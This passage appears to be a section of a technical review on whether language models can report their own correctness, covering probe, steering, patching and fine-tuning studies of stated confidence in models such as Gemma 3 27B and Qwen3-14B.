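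Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, added the direction of a correctness probe to the hidden states and changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points. The paper gives this figure for six models in one place and for Qwen2-7B alone in another.

Adding a direction to a hidden state, often called steering, can push the state to values it never takes in normal use. A change in the output shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but the model may never rely on it otherwise. A useful control is to add a random direction of the same length. *Decodable In-Context State* included this control when steering Pythia-1.4B on 271 questions the model had answered wrongly. Steering toward the right task fixed 241 answers, steering toward the task the probe picked fixed 174, and adding a random direction fixed 21. According to the paper, this still doesn't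 show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

Swapping, also called patching, uses values that the model itself produced. Researchers often replace the whole hidden state, which also carries over everything else about the other run, such as its topic and wording, so they need control swaps between runs with the same label. Cho and colleagues instead searched for the smallest part of the hidden state that flips the prediction when swapped between a right and a wrong answer, and found that it had at most five dimensions. Because the search selects dimensions that flip the prediction, it might also find some that the model doesn't normally rely on.

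Removing a direction tests whether the model's output depends on it. Researchers then have to measure the model's answers. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the signal, or it may have a copy at another token or layer. Cho and colleagues report that removing the correctness direction cut detection to chance. But a linear probe has to fail after that step, as it did for Lee and colleagues, so this result doesn't show that the model's answers got worse.

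### How Gemma 3 27B arrives at a stated confidence

Kumaran and colleagues combined all three interventions in the most detailed study of where stated confidence comes from. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions, then put each question and answer into a new prompt with instructions to rate the answer using a phrase such as "almost certain". The prompt ended in a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Those ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.12.

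The experiment tested whether the model works out its confidence at the colon, when it has to give a rating, or earlier. The line break after the answer comes before the request for a rating, so if changing the hidden state there changes the rating, the model must have formed some judgment of the answer by that point.

The researchers took the difference between hidden states from high-confidence and low-confidence answers and added it at one token and layer at a time. Adding it at the line break changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25, about 34–40% of the way through the model. Adding it at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, or 48–56%. Adding it at the token after the line break, at an earlier colon, or at the token just before the answer had no effect.

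They then overwrote the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials, so that the model could no longer judge the answer. Its rating dropped to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break in a single layer recovered part of the rating, most of all at layer 25. Restoring the state at the final colon recovered nearly all of the rating after layer 30. The colon result is less informative because the model computes its output directly from that token.

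The line break's hidden state might contain only the content of the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced it with a hidden state from a different question. A state from a low-confidence answer lowered the confidence rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with the same level of confidence, so the line break's state contains some information about confidence that transfers between questions.

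One test removed the signal by replacing the hidden state at the line break or at the final colon with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. This only partly disrupted the model's rating, so the model may have other routes to its rating, or copies of the signal in other layers.

The researchers also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the information travels. They used a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked 12 consecutive layers at a time:

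| Blocked link | Share of ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as the control | none |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information moves from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. But blocking the link from the colon to the line break changed ratings only about 11 percentage points more often than the control did. With the longer original prompt, blocking it had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or so tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the path through the line break is the main route to the rating in the settings they studied, but not the only one.

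The signal at the line break carries more information about stated confidence than the probabilities of the answer's tokens do. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38% at layer 40. The main results also held for a rating from 0 to 100, for maths and MMLU questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, swaps and patching also suggested that the line break carries the signal, but removing the state there had little visible effect, probably because the long reasoning carried the signal too.

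So at least part of what the model computes about its answer affects its stated confidence. It is less clear how much of a correctness probe's signal does, because the added directions separated high from low stated confidence, not right from wrong answers. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75.

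### What the signal after the answer predicts

The signal after the answer may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than the answer's correctness. That would fit Kumaran's finding, reported in *Not One Belief*, that stated confidence predicts commitment better than correctness. If so, a model could use the signal faithfully and still estimate its accuracy poorly, because it would mainly be reporting its commitment to the answer.

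*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested what else the signal at the line break can be used for. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, 75.5% of them correctly. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was right, and had it answer the trivia question again. The model confirmed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

A probe on the line break, at layer 30, predicted this yes/no verdict from a hidden state that comes before the request to check the answer:

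| What the probe had to predict | Probe | Best baseline without hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on any answer | 0.986 | 0.908 |
| The verdict on a wrong answer | 0.958 | 0.715 |
| Whether a wrong answer, once changed, became right | 0.614 | 0.475 |

The figures are AUROCs, and the baselines combined measures such as stated confidence and the answer's token probabilities. In another analysis of verdicts on wrong answers, the probe's AUROC is 0.892 instead of 0.958. When the researchers corrupted the answer, then restored the original hidden state at the line break, the model recovered some of its ability to spot errors, so the signal also affects the verdict.

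The paper concludes that the hidden state contains more information about the model's accuracy than the stated confidence does. The high AUROCs don't establish that, because the probe was predicting the model's own verdict. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would accept 68% of the wrong answers, as the verdict does. These results show that the model can report more of the signal through a yes/no question than through its confidence rating, so P(True) or a verdict is an important baseline for any correctness probe.

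The last row of the table is better evidence that the model has information it doesn't report. It concerns which errors the model could fix, and no baseline predicted these better than chance. The probe's advantage is real but small. The second attempt raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted, so its verdict strongly influenced whether it tried again.

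### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar (2026) are less optimistic. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, they argue that models encode their accuracy well, but that the step that produces the stated confidence doesn't use this information. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly the versions without instruction tuning.

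One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem. A linear probe on the first prompt predicted how often the model would be right over 50 attempts, and a probe on the second predicted its stated confidence. Both probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In Qwen2.5 7B, they explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

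Miao and Ungar then steered the model's stated confidence. They asked each question with 11 different notes that encouraged more or less confidence, and subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence replies from that of high-confidence replies to the same question. They averaged these differences over questions to get a direction, and added it to the hidden states while the model was stating its confidence. Adding a negative amount lowered the stated confidence, and adding a positive amount raised it. The direction from maths problems also worked on other question sets, and directions from the base models worked on the instruction-tuned versions.

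Their repair combines the two directions:

1. A probe estimates the model's chance of solving the question. Isotonic regression on validation questions then corrects the estimate.
2. On validation questions, the researchers try steering strengths from −2 to 2 and record the average stated confidence at each strength.
3. For each test question, they apply the strength that should produce the probe's estimate, and average the confidence over 50 replies.

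On maths problems, for example, Qwen2.5 7B had an average stated confidence of 66% without steering, 29% at a strength of −0.75 and 82% at 0.25. If the probe estimated a 29% chance of success, the repair would use a strength of about −0.75. The table shows the results on maths:

| Model | Mean confidence, strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength 0.75 | ECE before the repair | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
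| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The repair works, but it doesn't show that the model can use its own accuracy signal, because the probe supplies the number and steering makes the model output it. A researcher who wanted only a calibrated number could print the probe's estimate directly. The comparison also omits a baseline that recalibrates the model's stated confidence with the same labels. In Xi and colleagues' tests, this kind of recalibration removed the whole calibration gap on the kind of question used for fitting.

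Miao and Ungar also compared the two directions when a single prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They computed each direction as a difference of averages, and the cosine between the two fell from +0.26 in the confidence-only prompt to as low as −0.63. They attribute the drop to reasoning interfering with the model's confidence. But the hidden states came from the end of the prompt, and the prompt asked for the rating first, so the model hadn't started reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem is a more likely cause.

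### Whether right angles mean separate mechanisms

As with probes trained on different tasks, the angle between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how their scores relate. On the six toy hidden states from the section on training probes, weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.85. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated.

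Miao and Ungar acknowledge that comparing two single directions can miss a connection, so they compared larger parts of the hidden state. For each probe target, they found ten directions that help predict it, then measured the angles between the two sets. The average angle was between 76.0 and 79.6 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79.1 degrees for random sets of ten directions. This is better evidence that the model stores accuracy and stated confidence in different parts of the hidden state.

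A model that computed its stated confidence from its accuracy signal could still produce the same angles between the two directions, because a layer can read information along one direction and write its result along another. The direct test is to move the hidden state along the accuracy direction and check whether the stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar's steering experiments moved the hidden state along the confidence direction, which shows only that the stated confidence depends on that direction.

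Miao and Ungar's results are also compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because Miao and Ungar asked for confidence before the model answered, while Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's rating depends on a judgment it forms after answering. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC well above 0.5, so it is related to correctness.

### Components that raise the stated confidence

The stated confidence can also go wrong later, when the model turns its judgment into a number. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct that make this number too high. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99.

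For each wrong answer with high confidence, the researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with the right one, changing nothing else. They measured how strongly the model preferred high numbers over low ones when giving its rating. They then focused on cases where the right answer sharply lowered that preference, and traced which attention heads and feed-forward networks accounted for the difference.

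Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and each model used mostly the same ones across three question sets. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. In tests with substituted answers, these components responded to the presence of an answer, largely regardless of whether it was right.

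Zhao and colleagues then changed the outputs of the ten most important components while the model was giving its rating. These are the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after steering | Brier score before | Brier score after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |

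The Qwen figures are for a steering strength of 0.5 and the Llama figures for 0.6. Steering may mostly pull every Llama rating down toward the share of right answers, which would make Llama's result less impressive than it looks. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.16 and an ECE of 0. The AUROC before and after steering would show whether steering also made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

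Together with the Gemma experiments, these results fit a model that forms a partly informative judgment of its answer after giving it, then raises its stated confidence by an amount that hardly depends on whether the answer is correct. Its stated confidence would then be too high but still rank its answers better than chance, which is the pattern in most of the comparisons between probes and stated confidence. No study covered here has tested both steps in the same model.

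### Detected errors and wrong answers

Goel and colleagues planted errors in 500 multi-step maths problems by replacing an intermediate result with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. At its best layer, a linear probe detected the wrong result with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.994 across five model variants. Among the prompts with a planted error, the same probe performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, when predicting whether the error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

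The second result is less surprising given that the probe learned to detect planted errors. It gave nearly every prompt with an error a high score, so its scores did little to separate the harmful errors from the harmless ones. A probe trained to predict failure might do better. The planted errors also lowered the models' solve rate by only 4 to 8 points, from 23–31% on the unaltered problems.

Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step whenever the probe raised an alarm. This cut the share of prompts with an alarm from 96–100% to 32–39% but hardly improved accuracy. This suggests that the planted error was not the main reason for the wrong answers, which makes sense for models that fail most of these problems anyway. The researchers claim only that the signal can be decoded. They changed the prompt text, not the hidden states, so the experiment can't show whether the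 models used the signal.

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wanted to prove that a model can have the right answer in its hidden state but fail to use it. Their prompts assigned a word to a key, such as KEY1 = [apple], then assigned a different word to a second key, added filler text and asked for the first key's word. There were about 50 possible words, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

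They separated errors in which the model didn't output any of the possible words from errors in which it output the wrong one. For Qwen2.5-3B, with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on the last layer recovered the right word in 74% of the wrong-word errors, while a probe on layer 18 of 36 recovered it in 8%. With 512 tokens of filler, the last-layer probe recovered it in 39%.

The proof compares two amounts of information about the right word, V:

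I(V; f(H)) > I(V; Y)

Here I(V; X) is how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about V, f(H) is the probe's guess from the hidden state, and Y is the word the model chose. If the probe's guess contains more information about V than the model's choice does, the model hasn't used all the information about V in its hidden state.

The inequality would also hold for the model that always picks class 0, whose scores reveal the label. So Karim and colleagues' test shows that the model chose badly, but it doesn't show that the right word was missing from its scores. This matters especially for a probe on the last layer, because the model computes its scores directly from that hidden state.

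Their other experiments give some idea of where the errors arise. When they copied activations from a run in which the model was right into one in which it was wrong, late attention layers tended to restore the right word and late feed-forward networks tended to favour the wrong one. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the right assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. The model can therefore do the task when the word is nearby, but the repetition adds information to the prompt, so this result doesn't show that the hidden state already held information the model wasn't using. A classifier trained on the scores of the 50 words would be a better test. If it also recovered the right word in about 74% of the errors, the problem would lie in how the model chooses between its scores.

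## Training the model to state what the probe reads

Steering can make a model state a better-calibrated number, but a researcher has to supply that number for every question. Fine-tuning requires the probe only during training. Researchers write the probe's scores into the model's own answers as its stated confidence, train the model on those texts, and then ask it new questions. If a little training makes the model state what the probe reads, the model could probably already access that information when reporting its confidence. But enough training can give a model abilities it didn't have, so the conclusion depends on how much training it took, how well the effect generalizes to other questions, and what else the model could have learned from the same texts.

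Earlier studies trained models on whether answers were correct instead of on a probe's scores. As Xi and colleagues summarise them, Lin and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model to state the share of its answers that were right. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared probes with stated confidence and found that probes on models that had not been fine-tuned generalised poorly to new questions, so they trained a separate model to judge correctness.

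### How Xi and colleagues retrained Qwen3-14B

The experiment has five steps:

1. Sample. The original model writes 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions, each with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. Score. The probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and returns a probability p. The new confidence is 100p, rounded to a whole number between 1 and 100.
3. Overwrite. A program replaces the stated confidence after the answer, along with any confidence number in the reasoning. In the example of the European City of Culture, 85 becomes 66 in both places. The wrong answer, York, stays.
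4. Filter. Gemma 4 31B, another language model, rejects texts that state several conflicting confidence numbers. It then rates from 1 to 5 how well the wording fits the new number, since "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35 would teach the model to contradict itself. The researchers keep at most one text per question, and only if it rates 5.
5. Fine-tune. The researchers train Qwen3-14B-Base, the version from before instruction tuning, on 10,000 of the remaining texts. Errors in the confidence number count three times as much as errors in other tokens.

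Training can change every weight in the model and goes through the texts twice, in about 625 steps. It also starts from a different version of the model than the one the probe read. To check whether that matters, Xi and colleagues started from the original model instead, and calibration improved almost as much.

To find out which part of the procedure helps, they repeated it with other numbers written into the texts. The results for retrained models are averages over three training runs, while the first and last rows come from a single run of the original model. "Other sets" means the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA:

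| Confidence in the training texts | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| The model's original stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| Share of the question's 20 answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Share of the 20 answers that matched this one | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.876 | 0.753 |
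| Probe's score for this answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| The probe itself, on the original model | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.948 | 0.795 |

Training the model on its original confidence numbers changed little, so the improvement comes from the probe's scores and not from fine-tuning in general. That control run put no extra weight on the confidence number, but training on the probe's scores without the extra weight still gave ECEs of 0.033 and 0.129. The retrained model closes about 85% of the AUROC gap between the original stated confidence and the probe, both on TriviaQA and on the other sets. The pattern was the same for Ministral 3 8B, whose ECE fell from 0.247 to 0.029 on TriviaQA and from 0.634 to 0.140 on the other sets.

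Retraining lowered the model's stated confidence on some questions but not others. Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions by the original model's stated confidence. In the lowest tenth, the original model stated 68% on average and was right 14% of the time. The probe gave 19% and the retrained model stated 30%. In the highest tenth, the original model was right 99% of the time, and the retrained model still stated 99%.

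The retrained model's confidences are also more consistent with one another. When asked about several answers to the same question, at most one of which could be right, the original model gave confidences that added up to 229% on average. After retraining they added up to 138%, still above the maximum of 100%.

Retraining raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 72.9% to 74.9%, but the probe didn't cause the gain. It was almost the same with the original confidence numbers, and it disappeared when training started from the original model.

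### Why a less accurate label trained a better model

The model was better calibrated and ranked its answers better when trained on probe scores than when trained on the share of its answers to each question that were right. Yet with ten answers, that share was the more accurate estimate of how often the model succeeds on a question, with a typical error of 0.077 against 0.187 for the average probe score.

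The two labels differ in how they order the training texts and in how extreme their values are. Xi and colleagues separated these two differences by combining the order from one label with the values from the other. Suppose three texts have shares of right answers of 0, 0.5 and 1, and probe scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. Keeping the order of the shares but using the probe's values gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Keeping the probe's order but using the shares as values gives 0.5, 0 and 1.

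| Order from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | Share right | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| Share right | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| Probe | Share right | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

On new kinds of question, only training on the probe's ranking of the questions helped much. About 92% of the improvement in Brier score there came from questions that the retrained models almost never answered correctly. Training on the ranking taught the model to state low confidence on these questions better than training on each question's share of right answers did. Of 1,000 training questions, 104 had a share below 5%. On those, the model trained on shares missed its training targets by 27 points on average, and the model trained on probe scores missed its own by 14.

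Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on the model's hidden state. The share of right answers also varies for reasons the hidden state doesn't capture, so the model has to memorise that part question by question. They present this explanation as consistent with the data, not proven, and tested it only on Qwen.

The result may have a less interesting explanation. The probe's score is a weighted sum of hidden-state entries, which is a fairly simple function, and if it mostly tracks how obscure a question is, any model might learn it easily. The experiment shows that the probe's scores are easier to learn than the shares, but not that learning them requires access to this particular model's knowledge.

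Training on correctness can also work without a probe. Xi and colleagues tried ConfTuner, a 2025 method that trains only the final confidence number, with a version of the Brier score as the penalty. In a single run, it reached an ECE of 0.048 on TriviaQA and 0.125 on the other sets. Its AUROC on the other sets was 0.815, higher than that of any model trained on probe scores. So the probe may be more a convenient source of labels than a necessary one.

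ConfTuner's final stated confidence sometimes didn't match its reasoning. About 22% of its responses also stated a confidence before the final answer, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. One typical response reached about 60% in its reasoning and then stated 20%. For the model trained on probe scores, that share was 0.1%, because the researchers had rewritten both numbers in its training texts.

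Reinforcement learning gave mixed results. Xi and colleagues rewarded the model for right answers and well-calibrated confidence. Over 437 training steps, its average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, although accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. They had tuned this method only lightly. Part of the problem may also be that a model that almost always states about 90% produces few low numbers to reinforce. *Rewarding Doubt*, which used no probe, reports that a reward based on the logarithm of the stated probability substantially improved calibration and that the improvement carried over to unseen tasks.

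### The errors that remain

Xi and colleagues repeated the experiment on MMLU, where a model can be right by guessing. Retraining on probe scores lowered ECE from 0.085 to 0.023 on MMLU and from 0.127 to 0.058 on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. Retraining on the share of right answers made ECE slightly worse on both.

They asked each test question in four versions, with the options in a different order, and grouped the questions by how the model's answers changed. These are the average confidences:

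| | Same right answer every time | Answer changed with the order | Same wrong answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share actually right | 98–99% | 42–45% | 4–7% |
| Original stated confidence | 94% | 85% | 89% |
| Probe | 91% | 57% | 67% |
| Retrained on share right | 92% | 51% | 65% |
| Retrained on probe scores | 91% | 62% | 69% |

The retrained model can recognise many questions on which it is undecided, but it still gives 69% confidence to answers that are nearly always wrong, because fine-tuning on probe scores copies the probe's mistakes as well as its advantages. On MMLU training questions that the original model never answered correctly, the probe's average score was 0.71, so the training texts taught the model to be fairly confident about them.

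On SimpleQA, retraining cut ECE from 0.661 to 0.113, but the AUROC was only 0.671. The model learned that it usually gets such questions wrong, and is much less able to tell which ones it gets right.

### Small adapters

Fine-tuning every weight makes it hard to tell whether a small adjustment would have been enough. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 addition is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Together these hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

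Cacioli fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B with LoRA in an experiment that began with a failure. Before collecting any data, he had preregistered the plan, including the results that would lead him to stop. The training targets came from ten sampled answers per question, not from a probe. A question the model got right all ten times had a target of 95%, and one it never got right had a target of 5%. The plan also included a filter that kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the training texts wouldn't teach it wrong answers.

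That filter removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. The model then learned to state 95% almost every time, which was enough to fit its training texts. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, a result for which the plan called for stopping.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained again on all 2,000 questions, although the plan had not included this second run. The AUROC rose to 0.774. Because he chose the change after seeing why the first attempt had failed, he calls the result exploratory and says it needs replication. It comes from one model and one training run.

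The repaired model's two usual ratings, 5% and 95%, were both too extreme. Answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time, and answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time. Cacioli reports that the model recovered about 77.5% of the signal in the ten samples, whose AUROC was 0.999. That figure is the model's AUROC divided by the samples' AUROC, so guessing would score about 50%. If guessing counts as 0%, the model recovered 55%.

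Accuracy on trivia also dropped by 7.5 points, so the model's answers had changed along with its confidence. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on 2,000 trivia questions is unlikely to have taught the model that much about MMLU's 57 subjects. The retrained model used a different answer format, which needed its own parser, and Cacioli lists the format as one possible cause of the increase.

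The filter in Xi and colleagues' experiment had a milder version of the same problem. When Ministral was unsure, it tended to write long reasoning with several conflicting confidence numbers, and only about 19% of its answers with a probe score below 0.2 passed the filter. Selecting the 10,000 training texts to restore the original mix of difficulty and correctness lowered the average ECE from 0.123 to 0.105.

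A month after the Gemma experiment, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) used a probe's scores as the targets instead, training LoRA adapters on eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' stated confidence averaged 95–99%, while linear probes on seven of them had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. After training, stated confidence recovered 91–115% of the probe's discrimination in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Over six training runs per model, the AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B.

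A 70-billion-parameter model was harder to train. Two-stage training closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researcher read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the number the model stated. On GSM8K, these probabilities had an AUROC of 0.862, higher than the probe's, so the training must have drawn on something besides the probe's scores, such as information that a linear probe on one layer misses.

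*Making LLMs Say What They Know* also swapped hidden states at the token where the model gives its confidence. These swaps could both raise and lower the stated confidence, and they left 83% of the answers unchanged. A swap in the middle of the question did no better than chance. The paper interprets this as a routing problem, in which the information exists but doesn't reach the token where the model would use it. The swaps show where the information matters but don't identify which components carry it there.

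### Planted changes and learned preferences

Two studies outside the subject of correctness give clearer evidence that a report can depend on training, because the researchers knew exactly what there was to report. The first, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), altered the hidden states of eight open models and asked each whether anything had changed. None did better than guessing, and the overall AUROC for telling altered runs from unaltered ones was 0.5007. In the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the change, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model fine-tuned to report such changes then correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, even though the directions of the changes were new to it. Without such training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes/no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer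 gave some indication of whether its hidden states had been altered (AUROC 0.647). Still, detecting a disturbance is a different task from judging an answer, and a model that learns to do it may be learning something new.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products for 100 invented characters, each with random hidden preferences over features such as noise and price, but never trained it to describe those preferences. After 1,000 training steps, its choices closely matched the intended preferences (correlation 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its choices (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. When they removed the adapter's layers one by one, the later version responded 5 to 6 layers earlier, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. They tested this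 in Qwen3-14B, which had failed to describe its preferences after training on all 40 layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its descriptions markedly more accurate. They suggest that a model can report only information stored early enough for the mechanisms that put it into words. If that applies to correctness, the best probe layers in Qwen3-14B, 21 to 27, may be rather late, but nobody has tested this.

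### What the training may have taught

A retrained model that states a 20% chance that a wrong answer is correct may be using the signal the probe reads, through connections that existed before training or connections that training created. Or it may have learned from the training texts that answers to questions about obscure people tend to be wrong, which another model could learn just as well. It could also be doing some combination of these.

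The simplest control is shuffled targets, where the researcher trains a model on the same texts but assigns the confidence numbers to them at random. If this model improved as much as the one trained on the real targets, the gain would come from the format or from seeing more low numbers. Cacioli ran this control on Gemma and got an AUROC of 0.501, which is about chance. Both models fitted their training texts about equally well, so the one with shuffled targets had memorised numbers that didn't help on new questions. Xi and colleagues ran a similar control by training on the original confidence numbers. Neither control rules out that the model learned question difficulty, and the same is true of shuffled labels for a probe.

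Unseen domains are a stronger test only if they differ enough from the training domain. EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA all ask for facts, as TriviaQA does, and a model can spot an obscure name in any of them. The adapters from *Making LLMs Say What They Know* also transferred to two sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834.

The best evidence comes from MATH-500. After Xi and colleagues retrained their model on trivia alone, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.872 on these maths problems, against 0.718 for a model retrained on the same kind of texts with the original numbers. Cues about obscure names can't explain that difference. But the model writes out its reasoning before stating a number, so it may have learned to notice hesitation or a change of approach in its own text, which another model could also read. Also, about 90% of the answers were right, which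 leaves few errors to rank.

To test this, a researcher could train a second model, Ministral, on Qwen's questions, answers and probe scores, then have it rate Qwen's answers to new questions. If Ministral did as well as the retrained Qwen, the text alone could explain the result. If it did worse, Qwen might be using information that only Qwen has, or Ministral might just be worse at judging answers from text. To tell these apart, the researcher should also train Qwen on Ministral's labels and check whether each model is better at judging its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison for P(IK) and found that each model had only a small advantage on its own questions.

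No study covered here has run this control on a model retrained on probe scores. Xi and colleagues came closest by using Qwen3-14B-Base, a different version of the model from the one the probe had read. But the two versions share their original training and therefore most of their knowledge, so the result can't separate text cues from information specific to Qwen.

One result suggests that much of what the model learned is about the question rather than the particular answer. Giving every answer to a question the probe's average score as its confidence worked at least as well as giving each answer its own score. This fits the probe's weak ranking of answers to the same question. It doesn't settle whether the model learned to judge how hard a question looks or to judge whether it knows the answer.

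Another way to tell these apart is to teach the model the answers to a random half of a set of obscure questions, without training it on confidence, and then ask for its confidence on all of them. Its confidence would be higher on the half it had learned if it draws on its own knowledge, but similar on both halves if it judges difficulty from the text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that its training, which used an evolutionary search instead of a probe, improved models' self-assessment on newly acquired knowledge as well as on unseen datasets and languages. This is evidence that its method does more than teach models to judge difficulty, but it doesn't show the same for training on probe scores.

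It is harder to tell whether training uses an existing route from the signal to the model's statements or creates a new one, since either would let the trained model state the signal. Some evidence points to an existing route. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence agreed with the uncertainty in its direct answers better than chance before any task-specific fine-tuning, and that agreement improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* attributes its gains to a small share of the model's parameters, which fits a minor repair better than a new mechanism. Kumaran and colleagues' swaps showed that stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B, with no retraining, depended on the hidden state after the answer.

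To test whether training builds a connection between the correctness probe's direction and the model's stated confidence or strengthens an existing one, researchers could shift hidden states along that direction by the same amount before and after training and measure how much the stated confidence changes each time. If the confidence already changes before training, training strengthened an existing connection. If it changes only afterwards, training probably built the connection. Comparing models trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 texts would also help, because strengthening an existing connection should take fewer examples.
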